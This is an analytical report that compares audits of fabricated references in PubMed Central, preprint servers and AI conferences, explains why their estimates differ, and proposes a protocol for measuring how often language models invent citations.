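An audit checks the references in published papers, so its result doesn't depend on a prompt or on which model a researcher chose to test. Two teams audited PubMed Central in 2026, and their estimates for late 2025 differed by a factor of about 27, even though audits of the same collection and period should give similar results. Estimates from audits of the machine learning conference NeurIPS also differ severalfold.

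### Two audits of PubMed Central

PubMed Central (PMC) is the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical papers. For the *Lancet* audit, Topaz and four colleagues used the 2,471,758 papers in PMC's Open Access subset published between January 1, 2023 and February 18, 2026. These papers contained 125.6 million references. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the team checked only the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier.

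According to CIDRAP, the software looked up each identifier in PubMed and Crossref and compared the official record with the details in the paper's bibliography. It flagged the reference if the two were too different. A series of filters then removed likely false alarms, and the software searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A work found under a different identifier counted as a reference error, and one not found in any of the four counted as fabricated.

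This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The librarian Aaron Tay points out that the team reported the trend in two units. The first is the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference, which rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 for papers published by mid-February 2026. The second is the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The widely quoted twelvefold increase comes from the second unit.

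Zhao and colleagues used a different approach, which does not classify individual references as real or fabricated. They took a random 10% of PMC papers from 2020 to 2025, a sample of 374,807 papers with 19.2 million references, and searched for each reference's title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Under the rules in Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a title matched if it was within three single-character edits of a title in the database, if one title began or ended with the other, or if the two differed by only a small fraction of their length.

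GPT-4o-mini then removed non-academic sources, such as news articles, and re-extracted titles that the parser had garbled. The last step was a Google Scholar search. A title passed if it had its own record there or if at least three other works seemed to cite it.

Some genuine references always fail such a search, often because they cite journals that the databases cover poorly. The share that failed was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated it as the normal error rate and subtracted it:

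*estimated fabrication rate = unmatched share in a given month − unmatched share in November 2022*

They did the subtraction with a regression that also adjusts for changes in which journals the papers cite. For PMC, they excluded references to journals that had appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, because many of the unmatched references cited non-English journals.

They estimated that 0.27% of references in PMC papers were fabricated by August 2025, or 8,140 that month. This count must be for the whole collection, since the 10% sample contains only about 280,000 references per month. The estimate for that one month is twice the number of fabricated references the *Lancet* team found in more than three years of papers.

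### A 27-fold gap

The PMC papers in the second audit average 51 references each. At a fabrication rate of 0.27%, 10,000 such papers would contain about 1,400 fabricated references, compared with the *Lancet* team's figure of 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers.

| | *Lancet* audit | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.47 million | 374,807 (10% sample) |
| References per paper | 51, of which 39 checked | 51 |
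| First test | Does the identifier's record match? | Does the title exist? |
| Handling of ordinary errors | Filters and further searches | Subtraction of the rate before ChatGPT |
| Result | A list of individual references | An estimated total |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | 51.3 (October to December 2025) | about 1,400 (August 2025) |

The conversion is rough because it applies the 0.27% to every reference, including those without a title, which Zhao and colleagues could not search for. These made up 18.2% of references across their four collections. If that share holds for PMC, the figure falls to about 1,130 and the gap to 22-fold. But the *Lancet* figure is for a slightly later period, and the *Lancet* rate for August 2025 was probably lower, which would widen the gap.

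A small part of the gap comes from checking fewer references per paper. The *Lancet* rate for late 2025 is about 0.013% of the references the team checked, still only a twentieth of 0.27%.

### References without a PubMed identifier

The 28.5 million references the *Lancet* team did not check may contain most of the missing fabrications. A reader made this argument in a comment on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Few journals ask authors for PubMed identifiers, so publishers or PMC probably add most of them with matching software. The software should find no match for a work that doesn't exist, and so add no identifier. The audit would then include only the fabricated references that the software had wrongly matched to a real paper.

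Fabrications among the unchecked references could explain the whole gap. There are about 11.5 unchecked references per paper, and about 1.2% of these would have to be fabricated to account for all the missing fabrications. That is roughly 90 times the rate among the checked references, which is possible if the matching software leaves almost every invented work without an identifier.

Leaving out references without identifiers would have a much smaller effect if authors had copied the identifiers from a chatbot. In Seifi and Seyfi's neurocritical care test, 54.1% of the fabricated references had no identifier. If the same share held in published papers, the exclusion would hide just over half of the fabrications and reduce the gap only from 27-fold to about 12-fold. To explain the remaining 12-fold gap, the *Lancet* team's filters and searches would have to have missed more than nine in ten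 of the fabrications they did check.

The reader's account seems more likely for PMC, but neither team reports how many of its fabricated or unmatched references had identifiers. Someone could find out by searching for a few thousand of the unchecked references by title. If 1.2% are fabricated, a sample of 5,000 would include about 60 fabricated references.

The same reader gave an example from outside PMC, a 2025 materials science paper with at least nine references that had invented titles and dead DOIs. The reader found it, along with more than 300 other suspicious papers, by searching for bibliographies that named "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as coauthors.

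### The validation and its critics

The *Lancet* team tested its system on 500 records and reported a precision of 91%, meaning that 91% of the references the system called fabricated were fabricated. If the same precision applies to all 4,046 references it called fabricated, about 360 of them are real works. Correcting for this would lower the *Lancet* rate and slightly widen the gap.

Practical Neurology notes that the validation did not estimate how many fabricated references the system failed to catch, so the audit's sensitivity is unknown. Strict filters usually raise precision but lower sensitivity, so the audit could have missed most of the fabrications even with a precision of 91%.

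Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the findings were serious but that "we are lacking considerable details about the methods". *The Lancet* published the audit as a three-page letter, which left little room for such details. Flemyng said that confidence in the results should depend more on how the team designed and validated the AI system and corrected its errors than on the headline number.

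Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it gives a reference that supports a paper's conclusions the same weight as an incidental one. That difference affects how much harm fabricated references do, but not how many there are. Hosseini also considers inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations a bigger problem than wholly invented ones.

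Another reader noticed that the Google Scholar links on the *Lancet* website returned no results for two of the letter's own ten references. A search for a real work can easily fail, so this doesn't mean that those two works are fabricated, but it does show why the team needed filters.

### Whether the whole excess is fabrication

Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if something besides fabrication made references harder to match after 2022. They tested this by hand. For each collection, they drew 100 unmatched references from the third quarter of 2025, and eight students searched the web for them without using language models. If the method works, the share of these that are fabricated should be close to

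*excess ÷ (excess + normal error rate)*

For example, if the excess is 0.27% and the normal error rate is 0.1%, about 73 of the 100 should be fabricated. Zhao and colleagues describe the results as broadly consistent with the predictions. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the check can't confirm the exact rate, but it makes it unlikely that most of the excess has another cause. Even if half of the excess had another cause, the audits' rates would still differ by a factor of about 13.

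The Google Scholar rule could bias the trend. A wrong title passes once three works have cited it, and an error from 2020 has had more time to collect three citations than one from 2025. Recent papers may also be missing from the databases. Both biases are probably small, because they would make the unmatched share rise gradually over the whole period, but it stayed flat until late 2022 and then rose most steeply from mid-2024.

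Other choices make the estimate too low. The same rule passes an invented work once enough authors have copied the reference. The University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the *Lancet* audit, says other articles have already cited some of the fabricated works. Leaving out rarely cited journals also removes any invented reference that names an invented journal.

The figure of 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers is hard to reconcile with the reported increase in papers containing them. Zhao and colleagues report that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. In PMC, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by only 1.43 points. If the total increase in PMC was about 2 points, the 1,400 references would be in about 200 of the 10,000 papers, or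 seven in each, which seems too many for references that are supposed to be thinly spread. The increase may be an average over a longer period than August 2025 alone, in which case more papers would have been affected by that month.

The true rate is probably much closer to 0.27% than to 0.013%, because the *Lancet* team couldn't see most of the places where a fabricated reference could be. But the *Lancet* audit gives better evidence about individual papers. An editor could act on its list of 4,046 references, while the other method can't identify which unmatched references are false.

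### Preprints and working papers

Zhao and colleagues applied the same method to arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly the social sciences and law), where authors post papers without peer review.

| Collection | Papers | Estimated rate, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
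| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PMC | 374,807 (10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

They also estimated a total of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 across the four collections. The total includes a projection for September to December, which assumes that exponential growth continued.

The SSRN rate is the least certain. Dividing 767 by 1.91% gives only about 40,000 references for August 2025, roughly a tenth of the collection's monthly average. Zhao and colleagues got SSRN references from Crossref, which may not yet have had many of the references from recent papers. The papers whose references it did have may not be typical. The rise itself seems real, since it also appears when Zhao and colleagues restrict the data to social science papers.

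Peer review doesn't seem to explain the differences between collections. Peer-reviewed PMC papers had a slightly higher rate than bioRxiv preprints. Within PMC, rates were markedly higher in the tenth of journals with the lowest citation impact and lower in the top tenth, but journals in the middle had rates from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

Because arXiv moderates submissions, an audit of the papers it posts finds a somewhat lower rate of fabricated references than an audit of all submissions would. Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected, and estimate that the share of fabricated references in them was 2.2% by August 2025. They estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references in submissions still got through moderation.

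All of these estimates count only invented titles, so a reference passes if a model attaches the wrong authors to a real title. Zhao and colleagues, citing Tramèr's analysis *Trends in LLM-generated citations on arXiv*, argue that such cases are few compared with the fabrications they count. That would be a little surprising, because models often make this mistake. Researchers may be correcting these entries, or copying the official record once they find the paper.

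### Three counts at NeurIPS

In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues used GPTZero's own checker to scan 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, and had a person confirm each case they published. GPTZero has a commercial interest in the result. Fortune (2026) reported that ICLR, another large conference, had hired the company to screen submissions.

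The page gives the number of affected papers as both 51 and 53, but its table lists 51, or 1.1% of those scanned. This is a minimum, because Shmatko and colleagues say they found hundreds of hallucinated references and published 100. One paper accounts for 13 of those 100. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) also puts the share at about 1%, but it is not independent confirmation because Ansari analyzed 100 fabricated references from 53 NeurIPS papers, apparently the same ones.

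GPTZero's rule covers both invented works and real works with details changed in ways typical of AI, such as added or missing authors or a first name guessed from an initial. One reference in the table names a real paper but leaves out two of its authors and adds another. The rule excludes spelling mistakes, dead links and other errors that a person might make.

In a statement quoted in the blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), the conference responded that an author may have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference. This seems to happen. One listed paper's authors later told GPTZero which work they had meant to cite. That work had the same first author as the printed reference, but a different title and coauthors.

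Xu and colleagues audited eight conferences in AI and computer security from 2020 to 2025. They flagged references by title alone. Their hand-checked count of invalid references includes both untraceable works and real works cited with seriously wrong details.

| Conference | Papers, 2020–2025 | Papers with an invalid reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 20,387 | 308 | 1.51% |
| AAAI | 13,821 | 86 | 0.62% |
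| ICML | 11,192 | 104 | 0.93% |
| IJCAI | 5,535 | 51 | 0.92% |
| USENIX Security | 1,915 | 11 | 0.57% |
| CCS | 1,756 | 20 | 1.14% |
| IEEE S&P | 1,073 | 6 | 0.56% |
| NDSS | 702 | 18 | 2.56% |
| All | 56,381 | 604 | 1.07% |

NDSS has the highest rate, but with only 18 affected papers, its true rate could plausibly be between about 1.5% and 4%. For all eight conferences together, the yearly rate stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. More than half of the 2025 rate may therefore come from the kind of error that was already common before chatbots.

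Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report a much higher figure in *Phantom References*. About 1 in 20 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two references that cited a work that doesn't exist or gave a substantially wrong author list for a real one. They didn't count differences in year or venue, or small variations in names. They ran their own checker, RefChecker, on accepted papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security. RefChecker looks up each reference in several databases, then searches the web for any it can't find.

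The three teams use different units, but their data allow some direct comparisons. Of the 51 papers in GPTZero's table, 29 have at least two hallucinated references. Those 29 are 0.6% of the papers GPTZero scanned, about an eighth of the rate that Russinovich and colleagues report.

Xu and colleagues found 68 papers with two or more invalid references across all eight conferences and all six years. Even if all 68 had been at NeurIPS in 2025, they would be only 1.3% of that year's papers, so the true gap must be at least fourfold. If the rate of 1 in 20 also holds for USENIX Security alone, about 22 of its 2025 papers had two or more hallucinated references, but Xu and colleagues found only 11 USENIX papers with at least one across all six years.

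The author rule probably accounts for part of the difference, because Russinovich and colleagues count a reference with a real title and invented authors as fabricated, while a title check would miss it. The rule can't explain the gap with GPTZero, which also counts such references, but that gap may exist because GPTZero published only some of what it found.

Xu and colleagues' checker may also have missed many fabricated references. If it finds no match in the databases, it falls back on a general web search, which makes it easier for a false title to pass. They checked too few of the accepted references by hand to rule out thousands of misses, and a few hundred would explain the whole gap at NeurIPS.

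The higher figure could also include false alarms. Russinovich and colleagues call the references "likely hallucinated", and many references that look suspicious turn out to be genuine. *Testing Our Foundations* found that most suspicious references in computing education papers were mismatched records, acceptable variants or ordinary mistakes. Checking a few hundred of RefChecker's flags by hand would show how much of the 5% is fabricated.

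### Other conferences and *Nature*'s estimate

*HalluCitation Matters* covers the main conferences on language processing, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. The researchers extracted 741,656 references from 17,842 papers, including workshop papers, but screened only the references that mentioned arXiv or one of the ACL conferences. They found no close title match for 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, and a manual check confirmed at least one hallucinated reference in 295 of those papers.

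The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. It also rose during 2025, from 1.81% at NAACL in the spring to 1.91% at ACL in the summer and 3.70% at EMNLP in November. Rates can therefore differ considerably within a single year. AAAI meets early in the year and NeurIPS near the end, which may partly explain why their rates are so far apart in Xu and colleagues' audit.

The more flagged references a paper had, the more likely it was that at least one was fabricated. Only 5% of papers with a single flag had a fabricated reference, compared with 61% of those with four flags and all of those with nine or more. False flags caused by parsing mistakes and unusual titles seldom affect many references in one paper. But 123 of the 295 papers confirmed to contain a fabricated reference had just one flag, so checking only the heavily flagged papers would have missed them.

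*Testing Our Foundations* reports that 2.3% of the papers at the SIGCSE 2026 computing education symposium contained at least one hallucinated reference. The audit found 30 hallucinated references in total, across 14 papers.

*Nature* published the broadest estimate in April 2026, in a feature by Naddaf and Quill. Longreads (2026) describes the analysis as a collaboration with the screening company Grounded AI. According to Retraction Watch, the feature estimated that tens of thousands of 2025 papers "might include invalid references generated by AI".

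That implies a higher rate than the *Lancet* audit found. At the audit's rate of 1 affected paper in 458, there would be 20,000 affected papers among about 9 million, which is probably more than researchers publish in a year. But the references counted as "invalid" may include real works with wrong details, and the word "might" leaves it unclear how many cases anyone has confirmed.

### Longer reference lists

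A paper with more references has more chances to include a fabricated one. If references were independent, the share of papers with at least one would be

*share of papers affected = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ*

where *r* is the rate per reference and *n* is the number of references in each paper. With *r* at 0.27%, this gives 5% of papers with 20 references, 13% of papers with 51 and 33% of papers with 150. The actual shares are lower because fabricated references tend to occur together, but they still rise with the length of the list.

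This affects one of the *Lancet* team's main findings. CIDRAP reports that review articles had a 57% higher fabrication rate than other papers (16.7 versus 10.6 per 10,000 papers). These must be counts of affected papers, because the audit's overall average is 11.4 affected papers per 10,000 but 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000. Review articles usually cite many more works than other papers. If their reference lists are at least 57% longer, each reference may be no more likely to be fabricated than a reference in another paper.

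The same effect can make a very low rate per reference look alarming. Russinovich and colleagues found that the rate per reference was usually below 1%. The papers in Xu and colleagues' audit have an average of 39 references. With lists of that length, a rate of 0.9% would put two or more fabricated references in 1 in 20 papers even without clustering, and a lower rate would be enough with it.

But longer reference lists can't explain much of the recent rise. In the ACL audit, the average number of references per paper grew by only 17% between the first conference and the last, while the share of affected papers rose from 0.12% to 3.70%.

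### Trends over time

Audits agree much more closely on the direction of change than on the level. Both PMC audits place the start of the steep rise in mid-2024, although their estimates for late 2025 differ 27-fold. If a method misses the same share of fabrications every year, it lowers every year's estimate by the same proportion, so the timing of the rise doesn't change.

The size of the increase is harder to compare. The share of affected papers rose about ninefold in a year at the ACL conferences but only 1.8-fold in Xu and colleagues' audit, from an average of 0.89% to 1.61%. Ordinary errors can produce this kind of difference. Suppose the share of papers with an AI-generated fabrication rises eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.8%. If the audit also counts ordinary errors, found in another 0.8% of papers in both periods, the total rises from 0.9% to 1.6%, which is less than double.

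The timing of the rise gives some evidence about its cause. The *Lancet* team suggests that papers written with AI help reached PMC from mid-2024 because journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission. But Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references also rose most steeply from mid-2024 on arXiv and bioRxiv, where preprints appear within days. Publication delays therefore can't be the main reason the rise came so long after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it followed the arrival of AI search and research assistants that add citations automatically. Authors may also have taken a while to start trusting chatbots with their references.

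Language models are very likely the main cause of the increase. Fields where more abstracts show signs of AI writing have higher fabrication rates, with a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields, and the same link appears among individual papers. Paper mills and changes in which journals PMC indexes may also contribute, according to the *Lancet* team. The team found two authors whose 11 papers in one surgical journal contained 15 fabricated references, on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria.

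None of these audits can show which model produced a reference, because a bibliography doesn't record whether its author used ChatGPT, Claude or a reference manager, or whether the model could search the web. A paper from late 2025 may also contain references that its author collected with a model from 2024. *HalluCitation Matters* warns that authors can pick up a false entry from Google Scholar without using a language model.

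Prevalence also depends on who is writing. Zhao and colleagues compared last authors whose papers had fabricated references with last authors of similar papers without them. Before 2023, the first group had published 27% fewer papers in PMC and 73% fewer on SSRN. By 2025 the gap had largely closed because the first group had increased its output. If inexperienced authors write a growing share of papers, the fabrication rate can rise even if every model gets more accurate.

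The opposite mistake is also possible. As models improve, they may invent fewer titles but still get authors and identifiers wrong. An audit that checks only titles would then show the problem disappearing, while one like Russinovich and colleagues' would still find false author lists.

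## A protocol for measuring fabrication reliably

Researchers could avoid much of the disagreement between published rates by settling a few choices before they collect any references. There seems to be no agreed procedure for this, and standards for testing language models in general are also new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST about a draft guide, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Existing studies have already tried most of the steps a good protocol would need, but no single study has tried them all.

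### Defining the quantity

The first step is to write down in one sentence what the rate will measure. The sentence should give the model and date, the settings, whether search is on, the task and the population of topics. For example:

*The share of references that name no existing work, among those GPT-5.5 gives through its API on December 1, 2026, at low reasoning effort and without web search, in response to requests for ten papers on random topics from PubMed's subject headings.*

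This prevents readers from comparing rates that measure different things. Bernstein and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 fabricated 7.1% of its references on orthopedic surgery, and an earlier study by McCavitt and colleagues found 7.9% for the older ChatGPT-4o mini. The studies used different prompts, clinical guidelines, accounts and browsing conditions, so Bernstein and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the difference.

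Most settings are easier to control through an API than on a website. On ChatGPT's website, Bernstein and colleagues couldn't see the exact version of the model or its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Topaz and colleagues used APIs but still couldn't set the temperature of every model. Where they couldn't, they used the developer's default, which differs between companies.

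### Choosing topics and wordings

Next, researchers should draw topics at random from a published list, such as the subject classification that Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval used for economics. This stops them from favoring topics they know well or where they have already noticed a problem. They should also record roughly how many papers exist on each topic, so they can report separate rates for well-studied and obscure subjects.

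Each request should come in several wordings so that one odd phrase doesn't determine the result. Every wording should let the model give fewer references than requested, or none. If a prompt forbids an empty list, as the one by Xu and colleagues did, the test can't measure how often the model would have declined.

Repeating the test a few times shows how much the answers vary by chance. Each run needs a new chat, because a model can reuse or imitate its earlier answers. Walters and Wilder started a new chat for every topic, but Bernstein and colleagues started one for each clinical guideline, so as many as 29 questions may have shared a chat.

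### Keeping all the output

Researchers should save every response in full, including refusals and replies in the wrong format. Otherwise, the rate may describe only the responses that were easy to process. The small ByteDance model tested by Xu and colleagues gave only 11,090 usable references out of 28,800 requested, and 78.6% of those were fabricated. The rate for the full set could be from 30% to 92%, depending on how many of the missing 17,710 would have been fabricated.

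Publishing the output lets other researchers apply a different coding rule to it. Walters and Wilder published all 84 papers the models wrote, and Naser published the data from the ten-model test. Topaz and colleagues withheld their passages and complete outputs because these could identify published papers that contain fabricated references. A test based on a public list of topics would avoid this problem.

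### Coding the references

Coders should first decide whether the work exists, then judge the title, authors, year, venue, volume and pages, and identifier separately. For authors, they should distinguish missing names from invented ones. Anyone can then calculate the rate under a strict or lenient rule without repeating the searches. A single verdict for each reference doesn't allow this. Shi and colleagues, for example, gave the same label to references with no matching record and references with seriously wrong details.

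If a database search fails, the coder should check where the work would be listed if it existed, such as the journal issue's contents page or the publisher's catalog, before recording "no such work". If that isn't possible, the coder should record "undetermined". This keeps obscure but real works from being counted as fabricated.

Two people should code each reference independently, without knowing which model produced it, and a third should settle disagreements. A coder who knows that a reference came from GPT-3.5 may stop searching for it sooner than for one from GPT-5.5. Shuffling the references from all the models together helps hide their origin. The coders should record their verdicts before discussing them, so that the team can calculate percent agreement and Cohen's kappa.

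Bernstein and colleagues had five coders but couldn't measure how often they agreed, because each coded only the answers from their own account. The coders could have swapped some of their references.

The team should also log every search, with the database, query, date and best match. The measured rate can depend heavily on how far the search went. When Zhao and colleagues searched two large databases for references from published papers, 4.9% had no match. Removing non-academic sources reduced this to 2.33%, and correcting badly extracted titles reduced it to 1.54%. They had not yet searched Google Scholar. Without a log, readers can't tell which of these stages a study stopped at.

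### Adding references with known answers

Testing coders and software on references already known to be real or false shows how often they make mistakes. Badalova and Mayr ran five checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand, 33 of which had problems such as wrong titles, mismatched authors or incorrect DOIs. The last column gives the rate each checker would have produced if nobody had reviewed its flags.

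| Checker | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Apparent problem rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 37% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 55% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 63% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 65% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 74% |

The true rate was 32%. HalluCiteChecker's estimate came closest, but it missed almost half of the problem references, and its false alarms more than offset those misses. HalRef expects PDFs in the format of language processing conferences, which may partly explain its poor result. The references came from only three documents, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but every checker overestimated the rate.

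References already known to be real or fabricated are available from several sources. *Hallucination Detector* used GPTZero's 100 hand-checked fabrications from NeurIPS papers, though some of these are too easy to detect, with authors such as "John Doe and Jane Smith". *MuninAI* (2026) reports that the benchmark by Shi and colleagues has 6,475 real references and 2,967 fabricated ones. The known references should come from the same fields as the test and include real works in small journals, because checkers have the most trouble with those.

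### The figures to report

Researchers should sort each reference into one of four groups: no such work, real work with errors, fully correct, or undetermined. They should count declined requests as a fifth group, and report every figure as a share of all responses and again with declined requests excluded. The combined results of Topaz and colleagues can fill most of a table of these figures.

| Outcome | Share of all responses | Share of answered responses |
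|---|---|---|
| No such work | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| Real work with errors | 28.0% | 28.5% |
| Fully correct | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| Undetermined | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| Declined | 1.7% | |

The study had no category for undetermined references, so a real work that was missing from all four databases would count as fabricated. A study with undetermined references can report an upper limit for the fabrication rate that counts all of them as fabricated and a lower limit that counts none.

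When a prompt requests a list, studies should report the fabrication rate both as a share of the references requested and as a share of those supplied. A model that supplies seven references when asked for ten has in effect declined to give three. Comparing the two rates would show whether a low fabrication rate comes from better recall or from shorter lists.

Every rate also needs a confidence interval that allows for clustering. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) quantified this problem for language model tests. The simplest solution is to resample whole topics, as Topaz and colleagues resampled whole passages. Using data from 22 leading language models, NIST found that generalized linear mixed models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. In a citation study, a mixed model could separate variation between topics from variation between runs.

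Studies that rank many models also need to correct for the number of comparisons. With 26 models there are 325 pairs, and about 16 would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance if all the models were equally good. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that corrects for multiple comparisons and calculates clustered standard errors.

### How many references to collect

Suppose researchers expect a fabrication rate of about 30% and want a margin of error of 5 percentage points. If the references were independent, they would need

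*n = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 323*

With ten references per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between references from the same prompt, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The researchers therefore need about 900 references from about 90 prompts, each on a different topic. With shorter lists, they would have fewer references to code but would need more topics.

| References per prompt | Prompts needed | References to code |
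|---|---|---|
| 1 | 323 | 323 |
| 5 | 116 | 580 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 20 | 77 | 1,550 |
| 30 | 73 | 2,190 |

The test needs at least about 65 prompts, however long the lists are. The required sample also grows with the correlation. At a correlation of 0.34, the estimate for Grok 4 in the neurocritical care test, a test with ten references per prompt would need about 130 prompts, or 1,300 references. A pilot on about 20 topics would roughly estimate the correlation.

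Running all 90 prompts in three wordings, twice each, would produce 5,400 references. If the correlation stayed at 0.2 for all references on the same topic, this would reduce the margin of error only from 5 points to about 4.4. Using each wording for a third of the topics and repeating the prompts for only 20 topics would be more efficient.

Detecting a small difference between models takes a larger sample. Researchers would need about 1,250 independent references per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 30% from one of 25%, or about 3,500 if the references come in lists of ten with a correlation of 0.2 within each list. Giving both models the same topics should reduce the number needed, because a hard topic tends to raise both rates.

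### Auditing published papers

An audit should check every reference in a random sample of papers, including references without identifiers. The *Lancet* audit left these out, but they may account for most of the fabrications.

The auditors should also run the same checker on papers from before ChatGPT, so that they don't count ordinary errors as AI fabrications. The *Lancet* audit has no such baseline because it began with papers from January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues have one. Searching for their unmatched references again a year later would show how many were real works that the databases had not yet added.

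People should then check a sample of the flagged references to see how many are false alarms, and a sample of the unflagged ones to see how many fabrications the checker missed, which the *Lancet* team didn't measure. Retraction Watch reports that the team used AI to separate real fabrications from formatting differences, so checking a sample of the references that the AI dismissed would be especially useful.

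A database match doesn't prove that a reference is genuine either. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 464 candidates, and 225 of them were references that the software had linked to a real publication but whose listed authors seemed wrong. An audit of only unmatched references would have missed all 225.

A random sample of unflagged references would contain very few fabrications. The auditors could find more by oversampling weak matches and references from papers that already have a flagged reference, then weighting the results to match the whole collection.

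Finally, the audit should report rates per reference and per paper, along with the number of fabricated references in each affected paper. Practical Neurology reports that in the *Lancet* audit, 91% of affected papers had one or two fabricated references, but 246 had three or more. In one paper on urinary-diversion surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. That paper probably needs an investigation, while a paper with one false reference may need only a correction.

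Audits need far larger samples than tests of models. Estimating a prevalence of 0.3% to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 11,500 independent references. With 40 references per paper, even a correlation of 0.05 between references in the same paper would raise that to about 34,000 references from 850 papers.

### What the reporting guidelines leave out

Two medical guidelines cover parts of this protocol. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) introduced CHART, a checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems for studies of chatbots that summarize clinical evidence or give health advice. The same group had reviewed 137 such studies and found that fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the date of the queries or the number of chat sessions.

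*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) applies to biomedical uses of language models in general. It has 19 items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study.

A medical citation study could reasonably follow both checklists, since they complement each other. CHART covers separate chat sessions, the full output, blinding of evaluators, and the reason for the sample size. TRIPOD-LLM covers the model's settings, the share of data that more than one person labeled, and the agreement between labelers. Most of the items would also work in fields such as computer science or economics, although neither checklist was written for them.

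Neither CHART nor TRIPOD-LLM has a checklist item on whether web search was on, which databases the coders searched, how they treated partial errors, whether declined responses stayed in the denominator, or whether the intervals allow for clustering. Some general items come close, such as CHART's on the nature of any difference from the correct answer and TRIPOD-LLM's on the handling of missing data. But a study could satisfy both and still leave readers unable to compare its fabrication rate with another study's.

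Following a reporting guideline also doesn't make a study's methods sound. One study of five chatbots published its completed form for the CHART reporting guideline as *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*. The form has "N/A" for the reference standard and the study protocol, and lists no repeat queries. Huo and colleagues note that CHART is for reporting and that no tool yet exists for judging the quality of these studies.

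More general guides don't fill the gap. For example, the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out how to build an evaluation and interpret the results.

### Four studies against the protocol

In the table, "no" means that the study's published methods describe no such step.

| Step | Walters and Wilder | Xu and colleagues | Naser | Topaz and colleagues |
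|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics from a listed population | No | Yes | No | No |
| Several wordings | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Repeated runs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known search setting | Not stated | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Fields coded separately | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Two blind coders | No | No | No | No |
| Known real and false references | No | No | No | No |
| Declined responses counted | None occurred | No | No | Yes |
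| Intervals allow for clustering | No | Partly | No | Yes |

Xu and colleagues are rated "partly" for search because they changed search and reasoning together, and search may not have worked for every model. Their intervals account for the grouping of references within responses, but not of responses within subjects. Naser changed the kind of paper requested along with the wording, and combined title, authors and year into one match score.

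Topaz and colleagues followed the most steps, but their 55.4% isn't necessarily the best estimate of how often models fabricate references, because their choice of passages may have raised it a great deal. They reviewed every close title match by hand, which guards against accepting an invented work, but they describe no similar review of titles without a close match. As they acknowledge, a real work with a heavily reworded title could count as fabricated.

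Walters and Wilder followed few of the steps, partly because their study was small and early. But they searched for missing works so thoroughly that their judgments of individual citations are probably more reliable than the results of most automated tests.

### The cost of checking

People's time costs far more than the models do. Xu and colleagues paid about $800 for 22,800 requests, or 3.5 cents each. At that price, the 90 prompts in the sample-size example would cost about $3 per model.

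Coding the resulting 900 references twice would take 1,800 checks. The assistants in Xu and colleagues' audit of published papers each completed roughly 15 checks per working day. At that rate, checking one model's references would take 120 person-days. This is probably an overestimate, because the references in that audit were the hardest of 2.2 million and the assistants may have worked part-time.

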